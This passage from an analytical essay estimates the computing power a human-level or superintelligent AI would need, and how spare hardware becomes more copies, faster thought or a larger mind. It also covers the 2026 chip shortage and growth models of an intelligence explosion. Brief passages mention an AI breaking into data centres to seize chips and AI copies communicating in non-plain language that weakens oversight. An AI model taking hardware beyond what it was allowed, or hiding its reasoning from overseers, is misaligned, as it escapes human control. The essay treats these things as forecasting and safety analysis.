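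This works out at a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which looks implausibly low. Byrnes argued that synapses calculate as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex, for example, probably has to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, whereas a program can learn this once and reuse the result.

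In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. The first came from a reader who reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Compressed text of that length would take about 3 gigabytes, and possibly much more depending on what exactly Peek remembered, so Byrnes raised his limit from 10 gigabytes to 100. The second was that he had confused the information a mind has stored with the capacity it needs to learn. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case one turns out to be right. He thought this tracking would be relevant less than 1% of the time while an AI was running, and he left his 75% unchanged because he had already allowed for errors of this kind.

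The first correction is a bigger problem for the gaming PC than that suggests. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. Ten gigabytes would fit easily, and the card could read all of it 100 times a second. One hundred gigabytes would need five cards, or would have to be stored partly in the PC's ordinary memory, which the graphics chip reads much more slowly. Since 100 gigabytes is an upper limit, a human-level mind might still fit on one card, but the margin for memory is much smaller than the one Byrnes claimed for arithmetic.

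### Guesses far below and far above

Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested much lower figures. The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how much more capability better algorithms could get out of existing hardware. In his reply, which Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said a superintelligence could probably design a program that runs on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and thinks like a human at human speed. He thought human programmers might eventually do the same on a home computer from 1995, but he didn't know whether coming close would take them more like a hundred years or a thousand.

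Byrnes found no written argument for either claim. One objection to the 286 is that it is too slow to process what a person sees. Even a modest video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second has about nine million pixels a second, and a few operations on each would exceed the chip's clock speed. Byrnes also objected that a 286 can use at most 16 megabytes of memory, about a six-hundredth of his own lower estimate for a human mind. He doubted that this could hold enough knowledge to act like a human in a complicated world, or that such a slow chip could make up for the shortage by working things out afresh each time.

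Yudkowsky's guess that a 1995 computer could run a human-level mind is harder to refute, but a PC of that period performed around 10⁸ operations a second, about a millionth of what Byrnes allows. In chess, better software made up for a factor of 100 to 1,000 in hardware. For Yudkowsky to be right, software would have to make up for at least another factor of 1,000, and on a far more varied task.

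On the prediction site Metaculus, 108 people had estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need five years after its first demonstration. Their median in early 2023 was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, thousands of times Byrnes's figure. In the comments, he found only one detailed argument for such a high number, based on the physical limits of computation. He speculated that the forecasters were imagining a scaled-up language model with no important new ideas. The Metaculus question also required much less ability than von Neumann had, so a huge, crude model might meet its standard.

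The table converts the estimates into RTX 4090s, counting arithmetic alone.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Home computer of 1995 | about 10⁸ | about a millionth |
| Low end of Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ | about an eighth |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | about 1 |
| More likely than not enough, for Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | 12 |
| High end of Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁷ | 1,200 |
| Metaculus median, early 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3,600 |
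| Less than 10% likely to be too little, for Carlsmith | 10²¹ | 12 million |

Most of these figures fall between the two cases. Even at the top of Carlsmith's main range, matching the brain's arithmetic would take about 1,200 gaming cards, which many companies could buy. Only the last row comes close to the supercomputer case. If the first superintelligence needs most of the world's largest cluster, the most likely reason is either that its software uses hardware much less efficiently than the brain uses neurons, or that superintelligence takes thousands of times as much computation as a brain.

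### Why a graphics card might fall short

Several readers of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepted its synapse count but still thought one GPU would not be enough. A GPU reaches its advertised speed when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. In the brain, most pairs of neurons have no direct connection, and most synapses are idle at any moment. One commenter estimated that a GPU would have to treat the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as a table of 10¹⁵ entries, nearly all zeros, and process it 100 times a second. That comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about a thousand times the GPU's top speed.

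The same commenter expected the card to be limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data from memory to the processor, rather than by arithmetic speed. Running a single mind with 10¹⁴ synapses would mean fetching about 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10¹², so this would take about 100 cards. In the commenter's view, the fact that the brain stores only 10 gigabytes of useful information would not help, because compact storage usually requires extra computation. For example, a program can describe a three-dimensional scene with a small neural network, but it must then use the whole network to look up a single point, whereas a larger index would find the point in a few steps.

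Another commenter, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, reached a higher figure. He assumed one byte for each of 68 trillion connections and an update every millisecond. Seventeen data-centre GPUs could do the arithmetic at full speed, but holding the 68 terabytes would take about 960 GPUs, at a total cost of perhaps $50 million. He thought AI companies could easily afford that. His calculation suggests that a human-level mind would need far more than a desktop computer but far less than one of the world's largest machines.

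Byrnes replied that all this describes what it would take to copy the brain's layout onto a chip, which nobody needs to do. For example, groups of 100 neurons called minicolumns might each do a job that a programmer could write as a single unit. He also disputed the claim that the brain saves computation by using so many synapses. If a thought takes 0.3 seconds and the language areas are a tenth of a cortex that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the thought uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP. Running GPT-3 once forward and once backward, as in training, uses about 3 × 10¹¹, a tenth as much, so the brain does not seem unusually efficient.

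The comparison depends heavily on its assumptions. The commenter pointed out that if the brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is also within Byrnes's range, its language areas use less compute than GPT-3, and that GPT-3 needed far more training data than a person does. The comparison also assumes that one pass through GPT-3 does about as much useful thinking as a person does in 0.3 seconds, which is close to the point in dispute. Byrnes's general reply is stronger than this calculation. The objections show that a neuron-by-neuron copy of the brain would not run on a gaming PC, but he never proposed one. His conclusion depends on somebody understanding the brain's methods well enough to write them in a form that suits a GPU.

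Jacob Cannell doubts there is much room to improve on the brain. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues against the idea that an AI could become orders of magnitude more intelligent within days or hours, partly on the premise that brains are "already reasonably pareto-efficient". This means roughly that no design could improve on one measure, such as speed, without doing worse on another, such as energy use. Christiano similarly told Carlsmith that he expected the brain's methods to be close to the best possible for at least some tasks that use most of its resources.

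If Cannell is right, the brain estimate is close to the minimum as well as an upper bound, and Yudkowsky's 1995 computer could not run a human-level mind. Cannell's claim would not by itself rule out a gaming PC, because efficiency per watt is different from the number of operations needed. Byrnes noted that a chip using 1,000 times as much energy as the brain would cost only about $2 an hour in electricity. A reader of Cannell's post asked whether animal brains are efficient too. If they are, one efficient brain can still vastly outperform another, as human brains outperform those of chimpanzees. If they aren't, Cannell needs to explain why human brains would be different.

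### A current model on the same card

Existing AI models provide a check that doesn't depend on neuroscience. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes. Each parameter in use requires about two floating-point operations (FLOP), so each token requires roughly 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

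An RTX 4090 can do enough arithmetic to produce about 1,100 tokens a second, but its memory bandwidth would limit it to about 27 in a single conversation. At one byte per parameter, the chip has to fetch 37 gigabytes for each token. That is still faster than people talk. But the full model takes up 671 gigabytes, so holding it would take 28 of these cards. Memory is a much tighter limit than arithmetic here, as the commenters predicted for a brain-like AI.

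DeepSeek-V3 shows that a capable model can use far less arithmetic than most estimates of what it takes to match the brain. At 10 tokens a second it needs less than 10¹² FLOP/s, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. It has about four times as many parameters as GPT-3 but does only about a fifth as much arithmetic, because it uses a small share of them for each token while GPT-3 uses all of them. This design makes it easier for a desktop to run a model fast enough, but harder to fit the model in memory. DeepSeek-V3 is not a superintelligence, so we can't infer from it how much computation one would need.

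### Possible eventually and true of the first system

Byrnes's 75% applies three years after the method for building a von Neumann-level AI becomes widely known, which gives people time to make the software efficient. The period would be shorter if the AIs helped, and longer if only a few people knew the method. The Metaculus forecast allowed five years. Carlsmith asked only what hardware would be enough with the right software, and did not discuss how hard that software would be to create. None of the three estimated what hardware the first system would use.

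The first system could need far more hardware than Byrnes estimated. He thought the most likely way for his estimate to be badly wrong was that researchers would miss some principle that makes the brain efficient, make up for it with scale, and still not have found the principle several years later. Current practice somewhat supports this worry, since developers have improved their models partly by using much more computation.

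Byrnes argued that people run many more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or university group might find an algorithm that uses hardware much more efficiently and bring it to human level on the machines it already has. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects a discovery of this general kind to make the transition to superintelligence very sudden.

We can learn little about where the first success will come from by counting small experiments. A large cluster can run the same small experiments and also test ideas that work only at scale. But if what's missing is an idea, the group with the most chips may not be the first to have it. Byrnes's estimate is compatible with either outcome. The first system might fill a supercomputer, and an equally capable one might run on a gaming PC three years later.

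## How spare hardware becomes more copies, faster thought or a larger mind

Someone who moves a mind from a gaming PC to a large cluster can use the extra hardware to run more copies of it, to run it faster, or to run a larger version. All of these uses draw on the same stock of computation. Leaving memory aside, the trade between copies and speed is

C = N × s × c

where C is the cluster's speed in FLOP/s, N is the number of copies, s is how fast each thinks compared with a human, and c is the FLOP/s that one copy needs to think at human speed. A larger mind has a larger c.

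A cluster of about 200,000 H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI, reached that size in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a mind needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the top of Byrnes's estimate for human level, the cluster can run two million copies at human speed, but it can run only one copy of a mind that needs 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The last column of the table uses an estimate from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025.

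| FLOP/s one mind needs | Copies on the cluster | Copies on all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2 million | 200 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 × 10²⁰ | 1 | 100 |

The hundred copies in the bottom right corner could not all run in practice, because each needs 200,000 H100s working closely together in one place. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, is one of the largest known, and by Epoch AI's count it has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, enough for three copies.

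### Copies need work that divides

Copying an AI is the quickest way to use new hardware, because nobody has to write new code or train a new model. devrandom argued that a million human-level AIs could form what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence, a group that far outperforms any existing mind or organization because its members divide the work.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, puts a number on the serial bottlenecks that Sandberg described. If a fraction f of a project has to happen in sequence, N copies can finish it at most

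1 / (f + (1 − f)/N)

times sooner than one copy. Suppose 5% of a project is sequential. A hundred copies would finish it about 17 times sooner, and two million copies would finish it 20 times sooner. On that project, nearly all of the two million would be wasted, although they could work on other projects instead.

Some research can be divided among many copies of an AI. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine copies of its Claude model worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety and shared their findings in a common forum. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. Extra copies help less when their work has to wait for people, as in ordinary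 engineering at Anthropic. Claude now writes most of the company's code, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck. More copies would only add to the code awaiting review, unless the company let AIs do the reviewing too.

Several of devrandom's readers doubted that running a million copies would make much difference. One asked whether a hundred thousand instances of GPT-4 were together as smart as a GPT-7 would be, and thought that so far they were not. Others pointed out that identical minds have identical blind spots, and that the world already contains eight billion human minds. devrandom replied that those eight billion are busy supporting a civilization, whereas the AIs could all work on improving AI. The reader who had mentioned the eight billion then asked why, if AI research were the most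 valuable thing a million extra minds could do, far more people weren't already doing it. One possible answer is that few people are able to. Training a good researcher takes decades, but a developer with one AI that can do the research can run as many copies of it as its hardware allows.

Copies can also share what they learn in a way that people can't. One commenter described millions of copies doing ordinary work and sending the occasional hard case to a central cluster, which keeps training the model on those cases and sends every copy a small update. A critic objected that training a model on one task tends to make it worse at others, so specialists would beat a million identical generalists. The critic may be right, but specialists of the same type could still share updates.

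Limited memory can keep the number of copies well below the calculated two million. That many copies on 200,000 H100 chips would mean ten per chip, and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Copies that never change can share one set of parameters, so each needs only its own working memory, the record of what it is currently reading and thinking about. Copies that each learn from their own experience may need separate parameters. At 100 gigabytes per copy, Byrnes's upper limit for a human-level mind, the whole cluster would hold 160,000 copies.

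One of devrandom's commenters thought memory was already a tighter limit than arithmetic. If an AGI needs about 100 trillion parameters, as many as the brain has synapses, and each copy's working memory takes up 1% as much space as the parameters, then a million copies would need around ten million GPUs. This estimate depends heavily on the AGI's assumed size, which is far above Byrnes's figure.

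### Speed soon runs into delays inside the machine

Twenty thousand copies thinking at a hundred times human speed do as much thinking as two million at human speed, and they can finish a long chain of reasoning in a hundredth of the time. But a cluster can't simply use all its hardware to run one fast mind.

A language model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, and if the model is spread over many chips, they must also pass intermediate results to each other. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so reading all the parameters takes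 about 0.87 milliseconds. If that were the only delay, the model could write about 1,150 tokens a second.

Real machines are slower. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs of the previous Kimi model, it found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, from communication between chips, scheduling and similar causes. That delay alone limits a copy to 200 steps a second. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them together, can roughly triple the output. A copy on this kind of hardware can therefore produce at most about 600 tokens a second, even if many other racks are idle.

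Adding chips to a single copy shortens the time needed to read its parameters but increases the communication between them. *We wouldn't build a GPU today*, an essay on chip design, describes a paper that found an optimal cluster size for any given model, beyond which performance can get worse. According to the essay, tokens per second at a fixed cost rose by only about 25% with each of the last few generations of Nvidia chips, because network delay limited the gains.

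Designers can get around some of this. In 2023 the best published figure for a very large model was about 34 tokens a second. According to a later comment on *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, an essay by a researcher at Open Philanthropy, 100 had become common and special-purpose chips could run a 405-billion-parameter model at about 1,000. If human thought runs at around 10 tokens a second, as one of devrandom's commenters estimated, 1,000 is a hundred times human speed. Extra speed could therefore use up a factor of about a hundred out of the two million in the example. A mind with a different design would have different limits, though it would still have to move information between chips.

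An AI model can recover some speed by working in parallel, because it reads much faster than it writes. It could split into ten copies that each follow a different line of thought, then have every copy read what the others wrote before continuing.

### A larger mind needs new training

Nobody can enlarge a finished neural network just by giving it more memory and processors, because the extra parameters contain nothing until someone trains them. Developers have usually followed a rule from DeepMind's Chinchilla model, that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Training compute then grows with the square of the model's size, while running compute grows only in proportion to it. A comment on AI Impacts' blog gives the example of a model three times as large, which takes nine times as much compute to train and three times as much to run.

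Suppose the 200,000-chip cluster spent 100 days training the first superintelligence. A version ten times as large would need a hundred times as much computation to train, which would take about 27 years on the same machines. The owner could run a huge number of copies the day after training ended, but would need much more hardware or better software to train a larger mind in a useful time.

A larger mind could follow quickly only if the first training run used a small part of the available hardware. If a startup trained the first system on 2,000 chips, for example, the owner of the large cluster could train a system ten times as large in the same number of days.

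Owners can also let the model think for longer without changing it. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) describes several ways to make a trained model more capable by using more computation each time someone uses it. This works immediately, but it leaves less hardware for running copies. If each task takes a hundred times as much thinking, the cluster can handle a hundredth as many tasks at a time. For this reason, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* predicts that longer thinking will reduce the number of copies a developer can run on the day a new model is ready.

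### The surplus that training leaves behind

The number of copies a training cluster can run after training is easiest to calculate for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, as GPT-3 does.

Running a dense model with P parameters takes about 2P FLOP per token. Training takes about 6P per token, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which costs twice as much as running it forwards. If the developer trains on D tokens over T seconds, the cluster must deliver

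6PD / T FLOP/s.

A copy that produces r tokens a second needs 2Pr FLOP/s. Dividing the cluster's speed by the needs of one copy gives

copies = 3D / (T × r).

The number of copies that the training hardware could run does not depend on the model's size, which cancels out of the calculation. With 2 × 10¹³ training tokens, 100 days of training (8.64 million seconds) and 10 tokens a second per copy, the hardware could run about 700,000 copies.

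*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* derives the same relation and applies it to a larger run. It supposes that a developer trains a model for a year on 10²¹ FLOP/s, about a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time. The model would have about 11 trillion parameters, and its training hardware could then produce about 23 million tokens a second, enough for about 500,000 copies at 50 tokens a second. Because developers train larger models on more tokens, the number of copies the training hardware can run tends to grow with model size.

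devrandom reached a similar number from actual machines. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s, and one H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens a second with it. That is enough for 50 copies at 40 tokens a second, or 1.2 million on the whole cluster. The headline claim of "millions" is therefore a slight stretch, though Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also spoke of millions in 2024.

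The comparison also overstates the surplus because Llama 3 70B was a small model for the cluster. It trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would keep 24,000 H100s busy for only about eight days at 40% of their top speed. Meta was using the same kind of cluster to train a model of about 400 billion parameters. For a model large enough to need 100 days of training, the formula would give about 130,000 copies at 40 tokens a second each, or 520,000 at 10. devrandom's basic point still holds, since even 130,000 copies is a large population to acquire in one day.

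The formula leaves out several things that could move the answer by a factor of ten or more:

- **Attention.** To write each token, a language model looks back over everything it has read, so long documents cost more. By Epoch AI's estimate, the world's newest Nvidia chips could write 20 billion tokens a second when each request contains 8,000 tokens to read, but only 500 million when it contains 128,000. An AI that works on long projects is closer to the second figure.
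- **Idle arithmetic.** Chips that are writing spend much of their time waiting for memory. In the discussion of devrandom's post, one estimate was that they write three to ten times less efficiently than they read. That would cut 700,000 copies to somewhere between 70,000 and 230,000.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Developers now also train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success. This adds training compute that the formula doesn't count, so the cluster may be larger and the surplus bigger. It also tends to produce models that think for longer, which uses some of the surplus up.

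Developers can bring the number of copies back up by storing parameters less precisely or by training a smaller model to imitate the large one. A frontier training run probably leaves enough hardware for at least tens of thousands of copies, and perhaps millions.

Even in Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case, the cluster that trains the model could run many copies of it. Suppose that a developer has been waiting only for a cluster of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Running it at full speed for 100 days on 2 × 10¹³ tokens would train a dense model of about 14 trillion parameters. On the day training ends, the cluster would have enough processing power to run 700,000 copies. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of 180 H100s, so nobody could run it on a desktop. But the cluster could be divided into many groups of that size, each serving hundreds of copies that share the same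 parameters.

The surplus would disappear only if a system could become superintelligent from far less training data than today's methods use, learning at about the pace at which it thinks. Setting the formula equal to one copy, with the same 100 days and 10 tokens a second, gives about 29 million training tokens, the length of a few hundred books.

The supercomputer case could also arise if the superintelligence consists of many weaker copies. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* expects AI to match human researchers first through quantity, with systems that think for a very long time, hand out small subtasks, and generate many solutions to pick the best. Someone using such a system might take it for one brilliant mind. If it needed all 700,000 copies to reach superintelligence, the cluster would have no spare capacity from the start. devrandom listed this possibility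 as a reason the overhang might be smaller, because the hardware would already be in use when AI reached the critical level. *Before smart AI* also describes a safety benefit, which is that people could read the steps and none would contain a leap that a human couldn't follow. That benefit would shrink if developers trained the copies to communicate in something other than plain language.

### The shortage of 2026

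All this assumes that someone can get hold of the hardware. In 2026 there was not much to spare.

*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026) argues that the AI boom began with an overhang in a broad sense. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to making AI chips. There was plenty of digital text to train on, and most office work already took place on computers. The boom has since used up much of this slack. Newman reports that at least three times, Anthropic accidentally made its coding tool worse while trying to free up computing capacity.

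Newman also writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, but Epoch AI's figures don't support this. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports Epoch AI's figures, in which capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a range of 2.7 to 4.1. Over the roughly four years and four months to May 2026, that compounds to about 190-fold, and the top of the range gives less than 500-fold. The general argument doesn't need the larger number, because a 190-fold increase that still leaves customers short is good evidence of how fast demand has risen.

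The cost of renting a GPU for an hour also rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause. Demand for tokens appears to be growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows about 3.4-fold. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, and supply from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which make up roughly 40% of the world total, at 500 million to 20 billion. These ranges overlap widely, and a shortage was likely for long, demanding tasks but less clear for short ones.

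Chip supply can't catch up with demand quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that customers were still asking for more. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

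### How many agents run now

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Aditya Soni of Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the count covers only the company's most-used internal platform, so the total was probably higher.

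That is a large workforce but a small share of what Anthropic's hardware could run. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second and the model resembled Kimi K2.6, then at Epoch AI's rate for long requests, 30,000 agents would occupy about 10,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to perhaps 25,000 H100s. Anthropic probably had access to more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Claude may be much larger than Kimi, but the company could still have run several times as many agents by taking chips from its customers or from training. It evidently considered those uses more valuable. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and the agents may have contributed to that acceleration.

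### Busy chips can still be part of an overhang

During a chip shortage, few chips are idle, but busy chips still count towards a hardware overhang if their owners can immediately switch them to the new system.

Most AI chips that sit completely idle have not been installed. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating. The rest were probably in transit or waiting for power and cables, and would be unusable for weeks or months.

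Reassigning chips is much faster. A developer that has just finished a training run can load the new model onto the same machines that day. It can also take chips from its older models, though their customers would notice. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, and their frontier laboratories probably use only about half of that share. Much of the rest runs advertising and recommendation systems or serves cloud customers. Few people would need to agree to a change, since five companies held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

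Outsiders would have to rent chips, and the shortage would matter more in the supercomputer case. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which by then had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor. That is at most about $5.70 per H100 per hour, even if the whole sum were for Colossus 1. At that price, a mind that needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would cost less than 60 cents an hour to run, so its owner could outbid almost all current users of the chips. A mind that needs the 200,000-chip cluster would cost over $1 million an hour, or about $10 billion a year. A few companies could pay that, but they would first have to persuade another tenant to leave.

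Somebody could also seize the chips. A government could order data centres in its territory to run a particular system. It would know where to find them, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* has located 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of global AI compute. A thief, or an AI that had broken into the machines, could use them without getting the owner's permission or paying the market price. The shortage offers little protection against this, because chips already in use can be taken too.

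In the desktop case, gaming PCs are another stock of spare hardware. They sit unused for most of the day, and the shortage barely affects them because their owners don't need data-centre space. Most of the 100 million GPUs that factories were making each year are far weaker than an RTX 4090 and have too little memory for a large model. Even so, if one in a thousand could run a human-level mind, a single year's production would be enough for 100,000 copies.

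## Whether scarce compute stops an AI from improving itself

An AI with no spare hardware can still make room for more copies of itself by improving its own software, and those copies can help find the next improvement. In Shulman's 2008 thought experiment, this loop took off on a large stock of hardware and stalled on a small one. But in the simplest growth models that researchers now use, a shortage of hardware slows the loop but cannot stall it. Hardware is a firmer limit in models that account for the computation that experiments use.

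### When the researchers are software

The usual starting point is an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how it applies to AI:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. λ reflects how much progress is lost because researchers duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, doubling the speed of progress takes four times as many researchers. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 0, a team of constant size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. At any higher value, the percentage falls as the easy ideas run out.

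If AIs do all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power they run on, C, multiplied by the efficiency of their software, so L = CA. The equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves, and progress keeps getting faster. If λ is smaller than β, the rate falls and progress fizzles out. The amount of computing power, C, multiplies the rate but doesn't affect whether it rises or falls.

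If λ is 0.5 and the AI has a hundredth of the computing power, the growth rate falls by a factor of 100^0.5, or 10, so every stage takes ten times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency would take one month on the full hardware. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

| β | Computing power | First doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (explodes) | full | 1 month | 6 months |
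| 0.3 (explodes) | one hundredth | 10 months | 5 years |
| 0.6 (fizzles) | full | 1 month | 14 months |
| 0.6 (fizzles) | one hundredth | 10 months | 12 years |

With β at 0.3, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, regardless of the hardware. The compute shortage still turns a fast takeoff into a slow one, which is much of what Shulman and Sandberg hoped for.

How much a shortage slows research depends on λ. The hundredfold cut would make research a hundred times slower at λ = 1, but only about three times slower at λ = 0.25. If copies of an AI mostly duplicate each other's work, the project loses little with fewer of them.

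The equation leaves out human researchers, who would matter most when hardware is scarce. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, point out that the first AI able to do all AI research might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thinking. Ten million such AIs would then do only as much work as a few thousand people. On a cluster that could run only a few hundred of them, human researchers would still make nearly all the progress until the software became much more efficient.

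The model also describes a growing number of workers who never get smarter. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, since an AI could work on its intelligence as well as its efficiency.

### How fast ideas get harder

The loop explodes, meaning that progress accelerates, if λ exceeds β. Researchers usually express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

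Forethought illustrates the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers its efficiency has doubled, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next two doublings need 6 papers and then 18, they take 3 months and 4.5 months, because the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of AIs. If they need only 3 papers and then 4.5, they take 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. If this faster sequence continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

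To estimate r from history, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. Forethought's report collects estimates for several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard optimization method) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, per unit of data | 1.6 |
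| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson considered image recognition the most relevant of these fields, and its range is 0.8 to 2.4. They raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements that these figures miss, such as better ways of adapting a model after its main training. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 for the case considered here, in which the hardware stays fixed.

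*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) uses newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its starting point is the current pace of software improvements, which double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. With full automation, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and AI progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half if nothing else held it back. If automation had already shortened the first doubling to a month, the same acceleration would take about four months.

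These numbers only weakly support an explosion on fixed hardware, because two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1. Eth and Davidson are also among the 22 authors, so the two papers are not independent.

A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the years the estimates cover. Some advances that look like clever research may have been possible only because machines got larger. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute and fairly small ones at low compute. Researchers may have been picking the easiest ideas at each new scale, and an AI with fixed hardware would have no new scale to move to. Chan and colleagues accept that this would bias estimates of r upwards.

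The averages behind their forecast, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, show signs of the same bias. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, the opposite of the crowding that λ is supposed to measure. This would make sense if the extra researchers had arrived together with extra computers and the estimate attributed the effects of both to the researchers.

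The forecast also fits the supercomputer case badly. Chan and colleagues assume that an AI researcher costs about as much to run as today's systems, so one developer can run millions of them, whereas a system that fills a cluster is only one worker. They note that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, so a single superintelligence might still make faster progress than we would expect from one worker.

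### Thinking and testing on the same machine

The growth equation also leaves out the computing power that experiments use. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore replace the number of researchers with a research effort, F, that combines labour with the compute available for experiments:

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

F(K, L) = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

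K is compute for experiments, L is the combined labour of humans and AIs, and γ is the weight on compute. θ is a constant like δ, and φ is the same as 1−β. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace experiments. When σ is 1, the formula simplifies to K^γ L^(1−γ).

The next table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases but compute for experiments stays fixed. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

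| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

With σ at 0.5, unlimited thinking can at most double the effort, because the researchers are all waiting for results. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* contains a similar limit for the whole economy. In its growth model, if physical capital and technology stay fixed, unlimited thinking raises output only about fourfold.

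The condition for an explosion on fixed hardware changes with σ:

- Above 1, it is φ + λ > 1. This is the same as λ > β, so the need for experiments makes no difference to whether progress explodes.
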